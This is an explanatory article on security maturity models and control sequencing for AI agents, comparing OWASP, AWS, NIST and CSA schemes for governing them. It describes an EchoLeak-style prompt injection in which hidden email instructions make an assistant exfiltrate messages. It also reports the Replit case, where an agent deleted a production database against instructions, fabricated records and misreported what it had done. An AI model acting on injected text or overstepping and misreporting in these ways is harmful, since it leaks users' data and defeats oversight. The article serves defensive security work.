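# Security maturity frameworks for AI agents and the order in which to put controls in place

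## What a security maturity model is, and what AI agents change

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, to reach a goal. A company may run several kinds at once, such as one that summarises staff email, one that writes and runs code, and one that answers customers and can issue refunds. Any of them could do damage. To reduce that risk, the security team could restrict each agent's access, log every action, require a person to approve large refunds, run generated code in an isolated environment, or screen incoming text for attacks. Money and skilled staff are limited, and some measures depend on others (the team can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about), so the team has to choose an order.

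Each item on that list is a *control*, a technical or organisational measure that makes a security failure less likely or less damaging. *Sequencing* means deciding the order in which to introduce controls when they cannot all be introduced at once. A *maturity model* is a set of ordered *levels*, each with requirements, on which an assessor places an organisation, a deployment or a product. It also provides a ready-made sequence, since an organisation at level 2 that wants to reach level 3 works on the level 3 requirements. For most users, the people who sorted the practices into levels have therefore already decided what to do first.

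### What a level can mean

Maturity models are much older than AI agents. One of the best known, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), rates how well an organisation runs its processes. *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, a 2010 edition that has since been replaced, covers 22 process areas, such as project planning and risk management, and offers two arrangements. In the *staged* arrangement, an organisation reaches each maturity level from 2 to 5 by satisfying every area in a fixed set. Level 2 requires seven areas and level 3 adds eleven more, so an organisation that satisfies only six of the first seven is still at level 1. In the *continuous* arrangement, the organisation chooses its areas and raises each one separately on a scale from 0 to 3, which produces a profile instead of a single number. A profile fits the organisation's needs better but makes comparison with other organisations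 harder, so CMMI includes conversion rules.

According to CMMI, each maturity level is a necessary foundation for the next, and trying to skip one is "usually counterproductive". For example, many organisations start to collect the detailed statistics that belong to level 4 while their processes still vary from project to project, and then find that they cannot interpret the numbers. CMMI does allow exceptions. A level 1 organisation often benefits from setting up a process improvement group, although that belongs to level 3, and it may adopt any other practice early if it accepts that the practice could break down under pressure.

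The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took the continuous approach in its *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023). Zero trust means treating the network as already compromised and therefore checking each request for access. The model has five pillars (identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data) and four stages, from Traditional to Optimal. Each pillar advances at its own pace until it needs coordination with the others, which spreads the cost over time.

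CISA's model includes *least privilege* at every stage. This means giving a user, program or agent only the permissions its current task needs. At the Traditional stage, administrators apply it once, when they set up an account. By the Optimal stage, software continually adjusts permissions to what is just enough. So a plan for putting controls in place has to specify which control to build at each point and how strong to make it.

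Maturity models also differ in where their content comes from. A *descriptive* model records what organisations do, and a *prescriptive* one sets out what they should do. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is descriptive. Its publisher, Black Duck, says in *What is the BSIMM?* that the purpose is to describe what happens in software security programmes, not what someone thinks should happen. Assessors interview the people who run those programmes. Weir, Migues and colleagues (2021) estimate that assessing each organisation takes about one consultant-month and more than a dozen interviews, and the edition that Black Duck (2026) released in February draws on 111 organisations. The Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) shares an origin with BSIMM but is prescriptive. It is published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that provides free security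 guidance. OWASP SAMM has 15 practices with three levels each, and an organisation chooses a target level for each practice, which need not be the highest.

The word "level" means different things in these models. SAMM's lower levels hold activities that are typically easier to carry out and less formal. The meaning of BSIMM's levels has changed. InformIT described the levels of the early model, which was based on nine firms, as progressing from straightforward to advanced, and added that nobody had to finish level 1 before starting level 2. Brian Glas explains in OWASP SAMM's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model* that by the 2020 edition, the levels showed only how often assessors had seen an activity, with common activities at level 1 and rare ones at level 3.

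A control can therefore be at the lowest level of a maturity model because other controls depend on it, because it is easy to implement, or because everyone already has it. These are all good reasons to start with it, but they don't mean that it reduces risk more than other controls do, so a "level 1" control doesn't necessarily give the most protection for the money.

### How an agent works

An agent runs a language model in a loop. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a proposed maturity model for agents, lists what the loop adds: the agent plans, calls tools, reads and writes memory, acts on its surroundings and determines when to stop.

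Ordinary software typically combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any relevant notes saved in memory from earlier sessions into one text. The model generates more text from this, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as "search the mailbox for messages from this supplier". The software runs the tool with whatever accounts and keys the agent has, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit the developer set.

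An agent's language model only produces text. Damage comes when software turns that text into an action, and how much damage is possible depends on the permissions behind the tools. Conventional access control deals mostly with what data a person or program may reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that an agent also needs limits on what it may infer, which tools it may use and which actions it may take, with a check at the moment of action. It calls this action control.

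The loop brings failures that ordinary software security had little reason to consider. An agent may never stop, may do something irreversible, or may behave differently because the provider changed the model without notice. Naik and colleagues find that CMMI, SAMM, BSIMM and several related schemes do not address failures specific to agents, such as endless loops, consequential actions nobody approved, and instructions that arrive through a tool's output. They are arguing for their own model, but their criticism seems right. Black Duck does report that organisations in the latest BSIMM are adapting to AI, for example by ranking where AI-generated code is safe to use. However, people can inspect that code before they run it, whereas an agent's actions take effect immediately.

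### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is the failure that shapes most of the guidance on agents. An attacker places text in an agent's input, often inside a document or web page, that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, gives an example in his slides *Agentic Security* (January 2026). It is based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails a company and hides an instruction in the thread to reply with the full conversation and include earlier attachments. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, the assistant reads the hidden instruction along with the rest of the text and follows it, collecting old messages and files and sending them outside the company.

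The employee did not click on anything suspicious, and the attacker never logged in. The assistant used the employee's permissions, so a check on whether the account was allowed to read the mailbox and send mail would have passed at each step.

A model cannot reliably ignore instructions that come from documents, because it receives everything as one sequence of text. The developer's rules, the employee's request and the attacker's email are all in that sequence, and each influences what the model produces next. Developers mark which part is which and train models to give more weight to the user than to a document. But the marks are part of the same text, and the training creates only a tendency to favor the user, so an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

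Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers dealt with it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. The language models in general use have no equivalent. It isn't clear where to draw the line between instructions and data, since people legitimately ask agents to "do what the ticket says", which makes the ticket's text an instruction.

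This affects how far anyone can rely on a given control. A *model-based control* depends on a model's judgement, as with a classifier that looks for prompt injection, and a new phrasing may get past it. An *enforced control* is one that ordinary software applies outside the model, such as a rule that blocks all mail to addresses outside the company. The model's output cannot switch that rule off. (The rule can of course be badly written, or stop people from doing their work.)

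Much of the advice on agents concerns permissions because they determine an agent's *blast radius*, the most damage it could do if an attacker had full control of it. If an email assistant can read messages but has no way to send data outside the company, a successful prompt injection may still produce a false summary. If it can send mail to anyone, the same injection may leak the contents of the mailbox. Least privilege reduces the blast radius but doesn't make an injection less likely.

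### The ten risks on OWASP's list

In December 2025 OWASP published a list of ten categories of risk for agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, name them as follows, with codes that other guidance often uses:

- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack:** an attacker's text replaces the agent's goal with another one.
- **ASI02, Tool Misuse:** the agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way, for instance by deleting valid records when asked to tidy up.
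- **ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse:** the agent acts with credentials that it inherited or picked up from a user or another agent.
- **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities:** an outside tool, model or prompt that the agent loads brings malicious behaviour with it.
- **ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution:** crafted input leads the agent to write or run unsafe code.
- **ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning:** false content in the agent's memory or working text distorts its later tasks.
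- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication:** an attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents.
- **ASI08, Cascading Failures:** a single error or attack spreads through connected agents and grows on the way.
- **ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation:** a person approves a harmful action because the agent's account of it is convincing.
- **ASI10, Rogue Agents:** an agent departs from its purpose and goes on acting.

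The categories overlap, and one can lead to another. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to a person trusting the result. Some categories also include failures that don't involve an attacker. Sotiropoulos lists a case from the coding platform Replit under rogue agents. The agent invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

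The numbers don't set the order in which to address the risks. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), which runs the work on the list, more than 100 contributors took part over more than a year, and a board of outside experts reviewed the result. The list therefore rests on informed judgement and reported incidents, and a low number doesn't mean a risk has been measured as more frequent or more costly. Not all ten risks apply to every company, and one whose agents never exchange messages can leave ASI07 for later.

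### Why a working control need not come first

Each of these risks has controls supported by evidence, or at least by evidence that someone could collect. For example, a team can attack an agent with and without a classifier and count how many attacks succeed. The team can learn from this whether the classifier works, but not whether to install it before other controls.

Suppose, using invented figures, that injected emails would cost a company $1 million a year if it did nothing. A classifier would prevent 90% of the loss, a block on outgoing mail would prevent 95%, and the two work independently. If the company installs the classifier first, the classifier saves $900,000 a year. If it installs the block first, only $50,000 of expected loss remains, and adding the classifier saves $45,000, even though the classifier's test result is the same. With both controls in place, the company expects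 to lose $5,000 a year regardless of the order. The order matters in the months before both are installed, and for the many programmes that run out of money before they install every control. If the agent's job is to write to customers, the company can't use the block, and the classifier becomes a higher priority.

A test of one control cannot show where it belongs in the order, because that depends on what is already in place, what else the same money would buy, and what the agent has to be able to do. Evidence for an order would have to come from comparing the results of introducing the same controls in different sequences, either in similar organisations or in simulation.

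## Listing the agents and sorting them by what they can do

The first job is to list the agents the company runs, and few companies have a complete list. According to Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use or data access, and the average enterprise has an estimated 1,200 unofficial AI applications in use. In Backslash Security's *The 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), 63% of practitioners said they could not see where AI runs in their organisation and which systems it has access to, up from 56% the year before. These figures are good evidence that the gap is common, but they are weak evidence of its size because security vendors publish or sponsor many such surveys, and an "AI application" may be a chatbot that takes no actions.

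### Finding the agents

How to find an agent depends on where it runs. If its model runs at an outside provider, the agent must contact that provider on each pass through its loop, and those calls appear in the company's network records. A server that contacts a model provider hundreds of times overnight is probably running an agent, since no employee is typing. Network records don't show agents that run inside a software supplier's own cloud or models that run entirely on a laptop. They also may not show whether an AI account is personal or corporate. Netskope (2026), a security vendor, reports that 88% of organisations cannot tell the two apart.

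Data-loss prevention tools scan data leaving the company for patterns such as card numbers. They can reveal that someone pasted a customer list into a chatbot. However, a model may rewrite the list so that it no longer matches the pattern, and Netskope found that only 8% of organisations have controls that assess what the content means. These tools are therefore better at detecting careless employees than at detecting agents.

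Account records are often more useful, because an agent can't act on a company system without credentials. It may have its own service account, an access token, a role in the company's cloud, or permissions that an employee delegated to it. An administrator can list the outside applications that staff have allowed into their mailboxes and look up each unfamiliar name. Netskope's figures for agents' write access are 53% for collaboration tools, 40% for email, 25% for code repositories and 8% for identity providers, which control who can log in to everything else. The last figure is the smallest but the most worrying, because an agent that can change an identity provider may be able to give itself access to other systems.

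For agents that the company builds itself, a scanner can search code repositories and cloud accounts for agent frameworks and for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) draws on more than 500 such scans of its customers' systems in the last quarter of 2025. About one in five organisations had agent frameworks or MCP servers in production, and Snyk found three times as much AI when it counted all components instead of only models. These customers were early adopters, so the proportion is probably lower among other companies. Such a scan produces an *AI bill of materials*, a list of the models, datasets, tools and connectors in a system. OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a free program that generates one.

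Laptops need a separate search. Coding assistants often run there with the permissions of whoever is logged in, and according to Backslash Security, the usual tools for monitoring devices, data and AI traffic were not built to inspect these assistants. An administrator can look for installed programs, code editor extensions and the configuration files that connect an assistant to its tools.

Finally, the company can survey its staff. A survey is cheap and can reveal what an agent is for, which is hard to infer from a log. It only works if people answer honestly, so it helps to promise that nobody will get into trouble for an agent they report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) quotes Sotiropoulos, who counts people hiding their use of AI as a vulnerability in itself.

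One agent may appear in several of these searches, as traffic in one and an access token in another, so somebody has to match the records. Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) recommends a single view across cloud services, office software, the network and staff devices. The list also goes out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that seven of the 53 open-source agent projects OWASP tracks release updates at least daily, so an agent may gain a new tool between searches.

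### What to record about each agent

VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance for Security* lists five things to define for every agent: who owns it, which identity it uses, which tools it can call, whether it needs approval before it acts, and how to stop it. The owner approves, monitors and eventually retires the agent. Without an owner, nobody can say whether the agent still needs its permissions.

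An agent's identity matters when investigating an incident, because if the agent uses an employee's account, its actions look like the employee's in the logs. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued guidance on this in May 2026. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises the guidance as treating agents "as distinct principals", which in practice means giving each agent its own account.

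The data the agent can read and its connections to the outside world are also worth listing. With both recorded, a team can check for what the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", which Help Net Security describes as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data after a single successful prompt injection, because an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send private data out.

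Here is a possible record for an invented company with four agents. The coding agent has access to a *shell*, a text interface for running almost any program on a computer.

| | Office assistant | Coding agent | Customer-service agent | Procurement workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | IT manager | Head of engineering | Head of customer service | Head of purchasing |
| Identity | The employee's account | The developer's account, with a key to the production database | Its own service account | A service account for each of three agents |
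| Tools | Read mail and files, draft text | Edit files, run shell commands | Look up orders, refund up to $200, rebook deliveries | Check stock, collect quotes, place orders |
| Data | The employee's mail and files | Source code, customer database | Orders and contact details | Stock levels, prices, contracts |
| Outside connections | Incoming email | Web pages, software packages | Customers' messages, a courier's booking service | Suppliers' websites and email |
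| Autonomy | Runs when asked; the employee sends any draft | A developer sets the task; the agent then runs commands without asking | A customer's message starts it; nobody approves its actions | Starts when stock is low; a manager approves each order |
| How to stop it | Switch off the feature | End the process, cancel the key | Disable the account | Disable all three accounts |

The most important entry in the table is the key to the production database. A developer probably saved it on the laptop for convenience, which gave the agent access to it. The key would not appear in a list that recorded only "coding agent, approved".

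### OWASP's nine adoption tiers

Once the list exists, the company can group agents that are alike in what they can do, what they connect to and how freely they act. Each group is a *deployment class*. OWASP calls its classes *adoption tiers* and introduced them in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* in June 2026. There are nine, from AT0 to AT8. The definitions of the first six below come from Infosecurity Magazine, and the examples are invented:

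- **AT0, shadow AI:** staff adopt a tool without the organisation's knowledge or approval. An employee connects a personal agent to a work mailbox.
- **AT1, vendor embedded assistant:** the supplier controls everything and the organisation only uses it. An email program includes a button that summarises a thread.
- **AT2, platform integrated:** an AI platform works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code. A search assistant answers questions from the company's files.
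- **AT3, citizen developer agent:** someone who doesn't write code assembles an agent from ready-made parts, and it acts on real data. A recruiter sets one up to sort applications and update candidates' records.
- **AT4, code executing agent:** the agent writes code and runs it with local or cloud privileges. A developer asks it to fix a bug and run the tests.
- **AT5, custom in-house agent:** the organisation builds the agent and controls its identity, tools and boundaries. A retailer writes its own refund agent.

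The remaining tiers, AT6 to AT8, range from systems of several agents to federated systems, in which agents work across organisations. The procurement workflow belongs in this range, and would be at the upper end if its buying agent negotiated directly with a supplier's selling agent.

OWASP's model has nine tiers and five governance levels. The governance levels, numbered 0 to 4, rate how well an organisation can oversee its agents. Infosecurity Magazine lists only six tiers and four governance levels, although the same article describes the tiers as continuing to multi-agent and federated systems. VPN Central lists all five governance levels.

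The tiers are based on different criteria, so one agent can fit two definitions. AT0 depends on whether anyone approved the agent, AT3 and AT5 on who built it and how, AT4 on what it can do, and the top tiers on how many agents there are and whose they are. A coding agent that a developer installs without asking is at AT0 because nobody approved it and at AT4 because it runs code. It is sensible to treat AT0 as a temporary label and give the agent another tier as soon as someone finds it, because otherwise one of the company's most powerful agents could be overlooked at the bottom of the scale.

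OWASP's report also has a taxonomy that keeps these questions apart. As VPN Central describes it, OWASP groups agents in four ways:

- **What the agent does:** it may serve internal business processes, write code, deal with clients, assist one person, or run infrastructure.
- **How someone built it:** the options include an orchestration framework, a low-code platform, custom code, or a service that supplies agents.
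- **How it works with other agents:** it may act alone or as part of a larger system.
- **How much autonomy it has:** it may be supervised, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous.

Agents in all the other groups can also be sorted by autonomy. For example, Cyber Security News lists AgentSeek as a supervised personal agent and Aider, a coding tool, as semi-autonomous. Describing an agent on four dimensions is more precise than assigning it a tier, but the descriptions, like CMMI profiles, are harder to compare.

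### The four AWS scopes

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, sorts agents by two properties that people often confuse. *Agency* covers which systems an agent is permitted to reach, which operations it can perform and what it can change. *Autonomy* is how far it acts without human approval. An agent that may pay any invoice, but only after an accountant approves each payment, has high agency and low autonomy. An agent that files incoming mail into folders without being asked has low agency and high autonomy.

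The distinction is useful because agency and autonomy call for different controls. Permissions and boundaries limit agency, while approval steps and monitoring deal with autonomy. If the company is worried about the invoice agent, it can lower the payment limit or add a second approver, which protect against different failures. A lower limit still helps when the accountant approves a false invoice.

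AWS defines four scopes and explains them with an agent that arranges meetings:

- **Scope 1, no agency:** a person asks the agent to find a free time. It can read calendars but change nothing, and the person books the meeting.
- **Scope 2, prescribed agency:** the agent proposes a time and asks whether to send the invitation. It can make changes, but a person has to approve each one.
- **Scope 3, supervised agency:** a person asks for a meeting, and the agent chooses a time and books it without asking again.
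- **Scope 4, full agency:** nobody asks. The agent finds in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session itself.

AWS lists requirements for each scope in six areas, including identity, memory and logging. For example, Scope 1 requires authentication of users and services, and Scope 3 also requires the agent to have its own identity.

AWS starts by distinguishing agency from autonomy, but its scopes do not keep the two separate. Both rise together from none to limited, high and full, so an agent that is high on one and low on the other has no natural place. The invoice agent belongs to Scope 2 because an accountant approves every payment, yet Scope 2 is supposed to mean limited agency. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes adding more dimensions to the framework. A company can get much of the benefit more simply by recording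 agency and autonomy separately before it assigns a scope.

### NIST's single-agent and multi-agent cases

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. It is now writing *overlays*, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system by selecting controls and adjusting or adding to them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and controls for developers.

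NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* has one case for single-agent systems and another for multi-agent systems. It describes both as making decisions and acting with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals. The only difference is that a multi-agent system has several agents that cooperate and coordinate their actions. NIST doesn't divide agents further by permission or autonomy, so an agent that can look up the weather and one that can transfer money both fall under the single-agent case.

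On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so because an executive order of 29 September requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays cover the same five use cases as before and are not meant for more powerful systems. Earlier documents keep their old wording.

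NIST plans to cover agents in the last volume of the series. Its draft outline from January (NIST, 2026) lists an overview and four volumes of overlays, ending with NISTIR 8605D, which will cover both single agents and multi-agent systems. NIST intended to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page, updated on 20 October 2026, listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. So a company can already use NIST's two categories, but they don't yet come with a set of controls.

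In the outline, NIST assumes that an organisation already has a working security programme and has implemented the catalogue's baseline for moderate-impact systems. An overlay would then describe what to add for AI. It would be less useful to a company that has to decide whether to start with basic access control or a control specific to agents. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and may revise it.

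### The four agents under the three schemes

| Agent | OWASP tier | AWS scope | NIST use case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | AT1 | Scope 1 | Generative AI assistant |
| Coding agent | AT4 | Scope 3 | Single agent |
| Customer-service agent | AT5 | Scope 3, arguably 4 | Single agent |
| Procurement workflow | AT6 or above | Scope 2 or 4 | Multi-agent |

The schemes mostly agree on the office assistant, which is in the lowest class of approved use on both numbered scales. Under NIST's scheme it probably isn't an agent, because it only drafts text for a person to send. If the supplier adds a feature that sends mail after the employee clicks "approve", the assistant moves to Scope 2 but stays at AT1, since the supplier still controls it. Suppliers can add features like this in a routine update, which is a reason to recheck a bought product's class from time to time.

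AWS puts the coding agent and the customer-service agent in the same scope, whereas OWASP separates them, partly because of who built them. If the company had assembled the same customer-service agent on a low-code platform, with the same refund limit and access to orders, it would be at AT3 instead of AT5. Its worst possible mistake would cost just as much, but how much of the agent the company can inspect and alter would change.

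The AWS definitions are also unclear about the customer-service agent. Scope 3 requires a person to start the task, and a customer could count as that person. But AWS's example involves a user inside the organisation, and an anonymous member of the public doesn't provide comparable supervision. From the company's side, the agent responds to outside events all day without any employee involved, which is closer to Scope 4. Applying the stricter Scope 4 requirements for monitoring and identity would be safer.

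The classifications differ most for the procurement workflow. It starts itself when stock runs low, as a Scope 4 system does, but a manager approves every order, which is the defining feature of Scope 2. OWASP and NIST class it as a multi-agent system because three agents work together, whether or not anyone approves the orders. Both approaches are useful, because a team needs to know about the three agents to protect the messages between them and about the manager's approval to prevent fraudulent orders.

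### Whether a higher tier means more risk

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* explicitly links its scope numbers to risk, describing Scope 4 as the riskiest. Some connection is reasonable to expect, because when an agent starts its own tasks, people have fewer chances to notice a mistake, and when it works with another organisation's systems, its safety depends partly on security that the company doesn't control.

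Large companies seem to see it this way too, at least in part. ONUG's *Large Enterprise Requirements to Scale Agentic AI Part B* (2026) reports, from polling and discussion among enterprises, that capabilities they accept inside one trust domain become high-risk or unacceptable once agents operate across clouds, business units or outside services. That supports placing federated agents at the top of the scale. But the same companies regard the use of tools as the riskiest capability an agent has, because it turns a decision into a real action. Agents use tools in most tiers, and a lone agent may have more dangerous tools than a group. (The polling records what companies fear, which may differ from what they have lost.)

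An agent at a higher AWS scope can do less damage than one at a lower scope. AWS's meeting agent is at Scope 4 and acts without anyone asking, but if it can reach only calendars, the worst it can do is fill them with false meetings or reveal who is meeting whom. The invented company's coding agent is only at Scope 3, yet with the developer's key it could copy or delete the entire customer database.

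The OWASP tiers have the same problem. Suppose the company adds three agents that read public price lists, compare them and write a weekly summary for a manager. As a multi-agent system, they belong above AT5, while the coding agent is at AT4. If an attacker took over all three, the manager would get a misleading summary, which might lead to a bad purchase, whereas an attack on the coding agent might force the company to rebuild its database and notify every customer.

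In the Replit incident, this kind of agent deleted a production database. Help Net Security adds that the agent had explicit instructions to change nothing and that it also fabricated thousands of records. A single agent could delete the database because it had permission to do so.

Published security advisories offer some broader evidence, though it is hard to interpret. According to Help Net Security, the five projects with the most advisories are the workflow platform n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). All five are coding agents or semi-autonomous frameworks, so the most autonomous systems do not have the largest counts. However, 28 of the 53 projects in the survey are coding agents, and more people look for flaws in popular software. VPN Central reports that the number of advisories appears to follow adoption and community activity as well as autonomy.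 An advisory also describes a flaw in a product, and the damage from that flaw depends on the permissions each user has granted.

Experts have also become more concerned about permissions. Constantin (September 2026) reported in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that OWASP had raised "excessive agency" from sixth to third place in its separate list of risks for applications that use language models.

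A group of agents that can only read may still leak data if one of them reads private files, another reads untrusted web pages, and they share what they find. A request for a web page can carry stolen text in its address. The company therefore has to add up the permissions of all the agents in a group and check the total for Willison's combination. The three price agents pass this check because they have no private data to leak.

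A tier or scope is still worth recording because it helps to show who controls the agent and what kind of oversight is possible. The company should record the blast radius next to it, then decide which agent needs attention first based on the blast radius and how easily an attacker or a mistake could cause the damage. In the invented company, that is the coding agent. Taking away its production key would remove the largest potential loss in the inventory but leave the agent at AT4 and Scope 3.

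## Setting the governance each kind of agent needs

The invented company now knows that its coding agent could do the most damage. It doesn't yet know how closely someone has to watch that agent, or whether anyone at the company can. These are questions of governance, which covers who may approve an agent, who is responsible for it, what the logs record, who reads them and how fast someone can stop it. Ariel Fogel of the security firm Pillar Security, who co-led OWASP's June report, told a conference audience that most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel complained that governance is still at a level meant for AI copilots, while teams already run custom and multi-agent systems.

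### OWASP's governance levels

The easiest way to tell the levels apart is to imagine an assessor asking about a single agent. The descriptions below follow Infosecurity Magazine, but the examples are invented. They involve the customer-service agent that can refund up to $200 without approval.

- **Level 0, unaware and ad hoc:** nobody has recognised that agents bring risks of their own. The company has no policies for them and no AI bill of materials, it logs very little, and staff handle an incident like any other IT fault. The assessor asks who approved the refund agent, and nobody knows.
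- **Level 1, experimentation without guardrails:** the company runs pilots without setting limits on what an agent may decide or when it must hand over to a person. There is a general AI policy, and someone occasionally attacks an agent as a test. The assessor reads the policy and finds nothing about refunds.
- **Level 2, policy-defined, human in the loop:** formal policies link each use to the laws that apply to it, a person must approve high-impact decisions, and governance has a named owner. The company keeps logs but checks them only periodically. The assessor finds a written rule that staff decide refunds above $200, and the minutes of a monthly review.
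- **Level 3, integrated, continuous oversight:** the company treats agents as critical infrastructure. Dashboards show unusual behaviour as it happens, staff can pause an agent with a kill switch, and software enforces the policies. The assessor asks someone to use the switch and watches the refunds stop.

The magazine's list stops there and omits the level 4 that VPN Central includes. But it describes governance maturity as rising to adaptive automated enforcement, which might mean software that lowers the refund limit by itself when refunds suddenly increase.

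Much of the practical difference is between levels 2 and 3. Suppose the agent issues 100 refunds a day and a group of fraudsters learns how to get $200 every time. The level 2 rule about larger refunds doesn't help, because each refund is within the limit. If the company reviews the logs once a month, it could lose $600,000 before anyone looks. A level 3 alarm on the hourly total could end the fraud on the first day.

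A company at level 1 can set up that alarm without working through level 2 first. Disabling one agent's account is also a simple kill switch that takes almost no preparation. OWASP's levels describe how well an organisation governs agents overall, but some level 3 measures take little effort to introduce for a single agent, long before the whole organisation reaches that level.

### Matching governance to the agent

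OWASP combines these levels with its adoption tiers in a table where each cell pairs a type of agent with a level of governance. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a green cell means that governance matches the deployment, a yellow cell that the security and governance teams may not have full oversight, and a red cell that the company has deployed the agent without the right level of governance. Fogel advised against operating in the red cells.

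The coding agent, for example, is at AT4. It runs code with a developer's privileges, including access to the production database, and no one would notice a harmful command until after it had run. The company has a general AI policy and tested one agent last year, but no one has decided which commands the coding agent may run, and no one is clearly responsible for it. This is level 1 governance, and a company should treat its combination with AT4 as red.

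OWASP says the company can invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until existing controls are sufficient.

The first would mean at least naming an owner, limiting commands and requiring approval for changes to production. Even then the company would only be at level 2, and a monthly log review is little protection against a program that can delete a database in seconds. Fogel argued that monitoring has to work as fast as the agents do. OWASP's recommendations therefore include live baselines of normal behaviour, real-time containment, credentials that expire quickly and a joint incident process for the safety and security teams. Building these could easily take months.

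The second response is much quicker. An administrator can immediately cancel the production key, move the agent into an isolated environment with test data, and require the developer to approve any command that reaches outside that environment. Developers lose the convenience of debugging against live data, but the company can restore permissions as its oversight improves.

However, cutting an agent's permissions often leaves it in the same cell. Without its production key, the coding agent is still at AT4 and the company's governance is still at level 1, so a team that judged its progress by colour alone would see no improvement even after removing most of the danger. It makes more sense to use the colour to find agents that need attention and the blast radius to judge whether the cuts go far enough. This fits the procedure Sotiropoulos recommended at the same conference, which is to find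 the most advanced agents in use, prioritise the riskiest work, and decide whether to invest or constrain.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's programme model

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) begins with an organisation's whole security programme, rather than with an agent as OWASP's table does. This programme consists of the people, processes and tools that protect all the organisation's AI. The AISMM assumes that the organisation already has an ordinary security programme and describes what to change for AI. The Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, adapted the structure from a cloud security model that hundreds of organisations have used.

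The AISMM has twelve categories in three domains:

| Domain | Categories |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance; organisation management; identity and access; security monitoring |
| Structural | Infrastructure; models; applications; data |
| Procedural | Risk and provider assessment; AI-supported development and supply chain; privacy, compliance and audit; incident response |

"Organisation management" means enforcing governance decisions by technical means, for example by blocking unapproved AI services in the company's cloud accounts. The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. Level 1 has no requirements because an organisation at that level has no AI-specific capabilities to measure. Each category has one to three indicators at each level from 2 to 5, so the model has 48 to 144 indicators in total.

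The Alliance chose these indicators because they separate one level from the next. For example, one level 2 indicator is that staff manually reconcile records from three sources, which shows that the organisation has a repeatable process but hasn't yet reached level 3. The Alliance leaves manual reconciliation out of its AI Controls Matrix, a full catalogue of controls, because nobody would recommend it as a final goal. The maturity model, in turn, omits many of the catalogue's controls because they don't help to distinguish levels.

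According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an organisation that meets an indicator is probably at or near that maturity level, because organisations that do this one thing tend to have the other capabilities too. That inference no longer holds if a team implements only the indicators to raise its score, so a team deciding which controls to build, and in what order, can't use the indicators as its list. A company may replace an indicator with its own if the substitute represents the same maturity. A companion document explains the reason for each indicator and the evidence an assessor should look for.

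Every indicator is also labelled with one or more *deployment types*, based on where the model runs. In a self-hosted deployment, the organisation runs the model on its own infrastructure. In a platform deployment, it uses a model through a managed cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock. In the third type, it uses a model directly through a provider's programming interface or as a feature of a software product. A company that only buys finished products can filter out the indicators meant for other deployments. But the types don't distinguish agents by what they can do. The invented company's office assistant and its coding agent could both use a provider's model directly, even though only one of them can delete the customer database.

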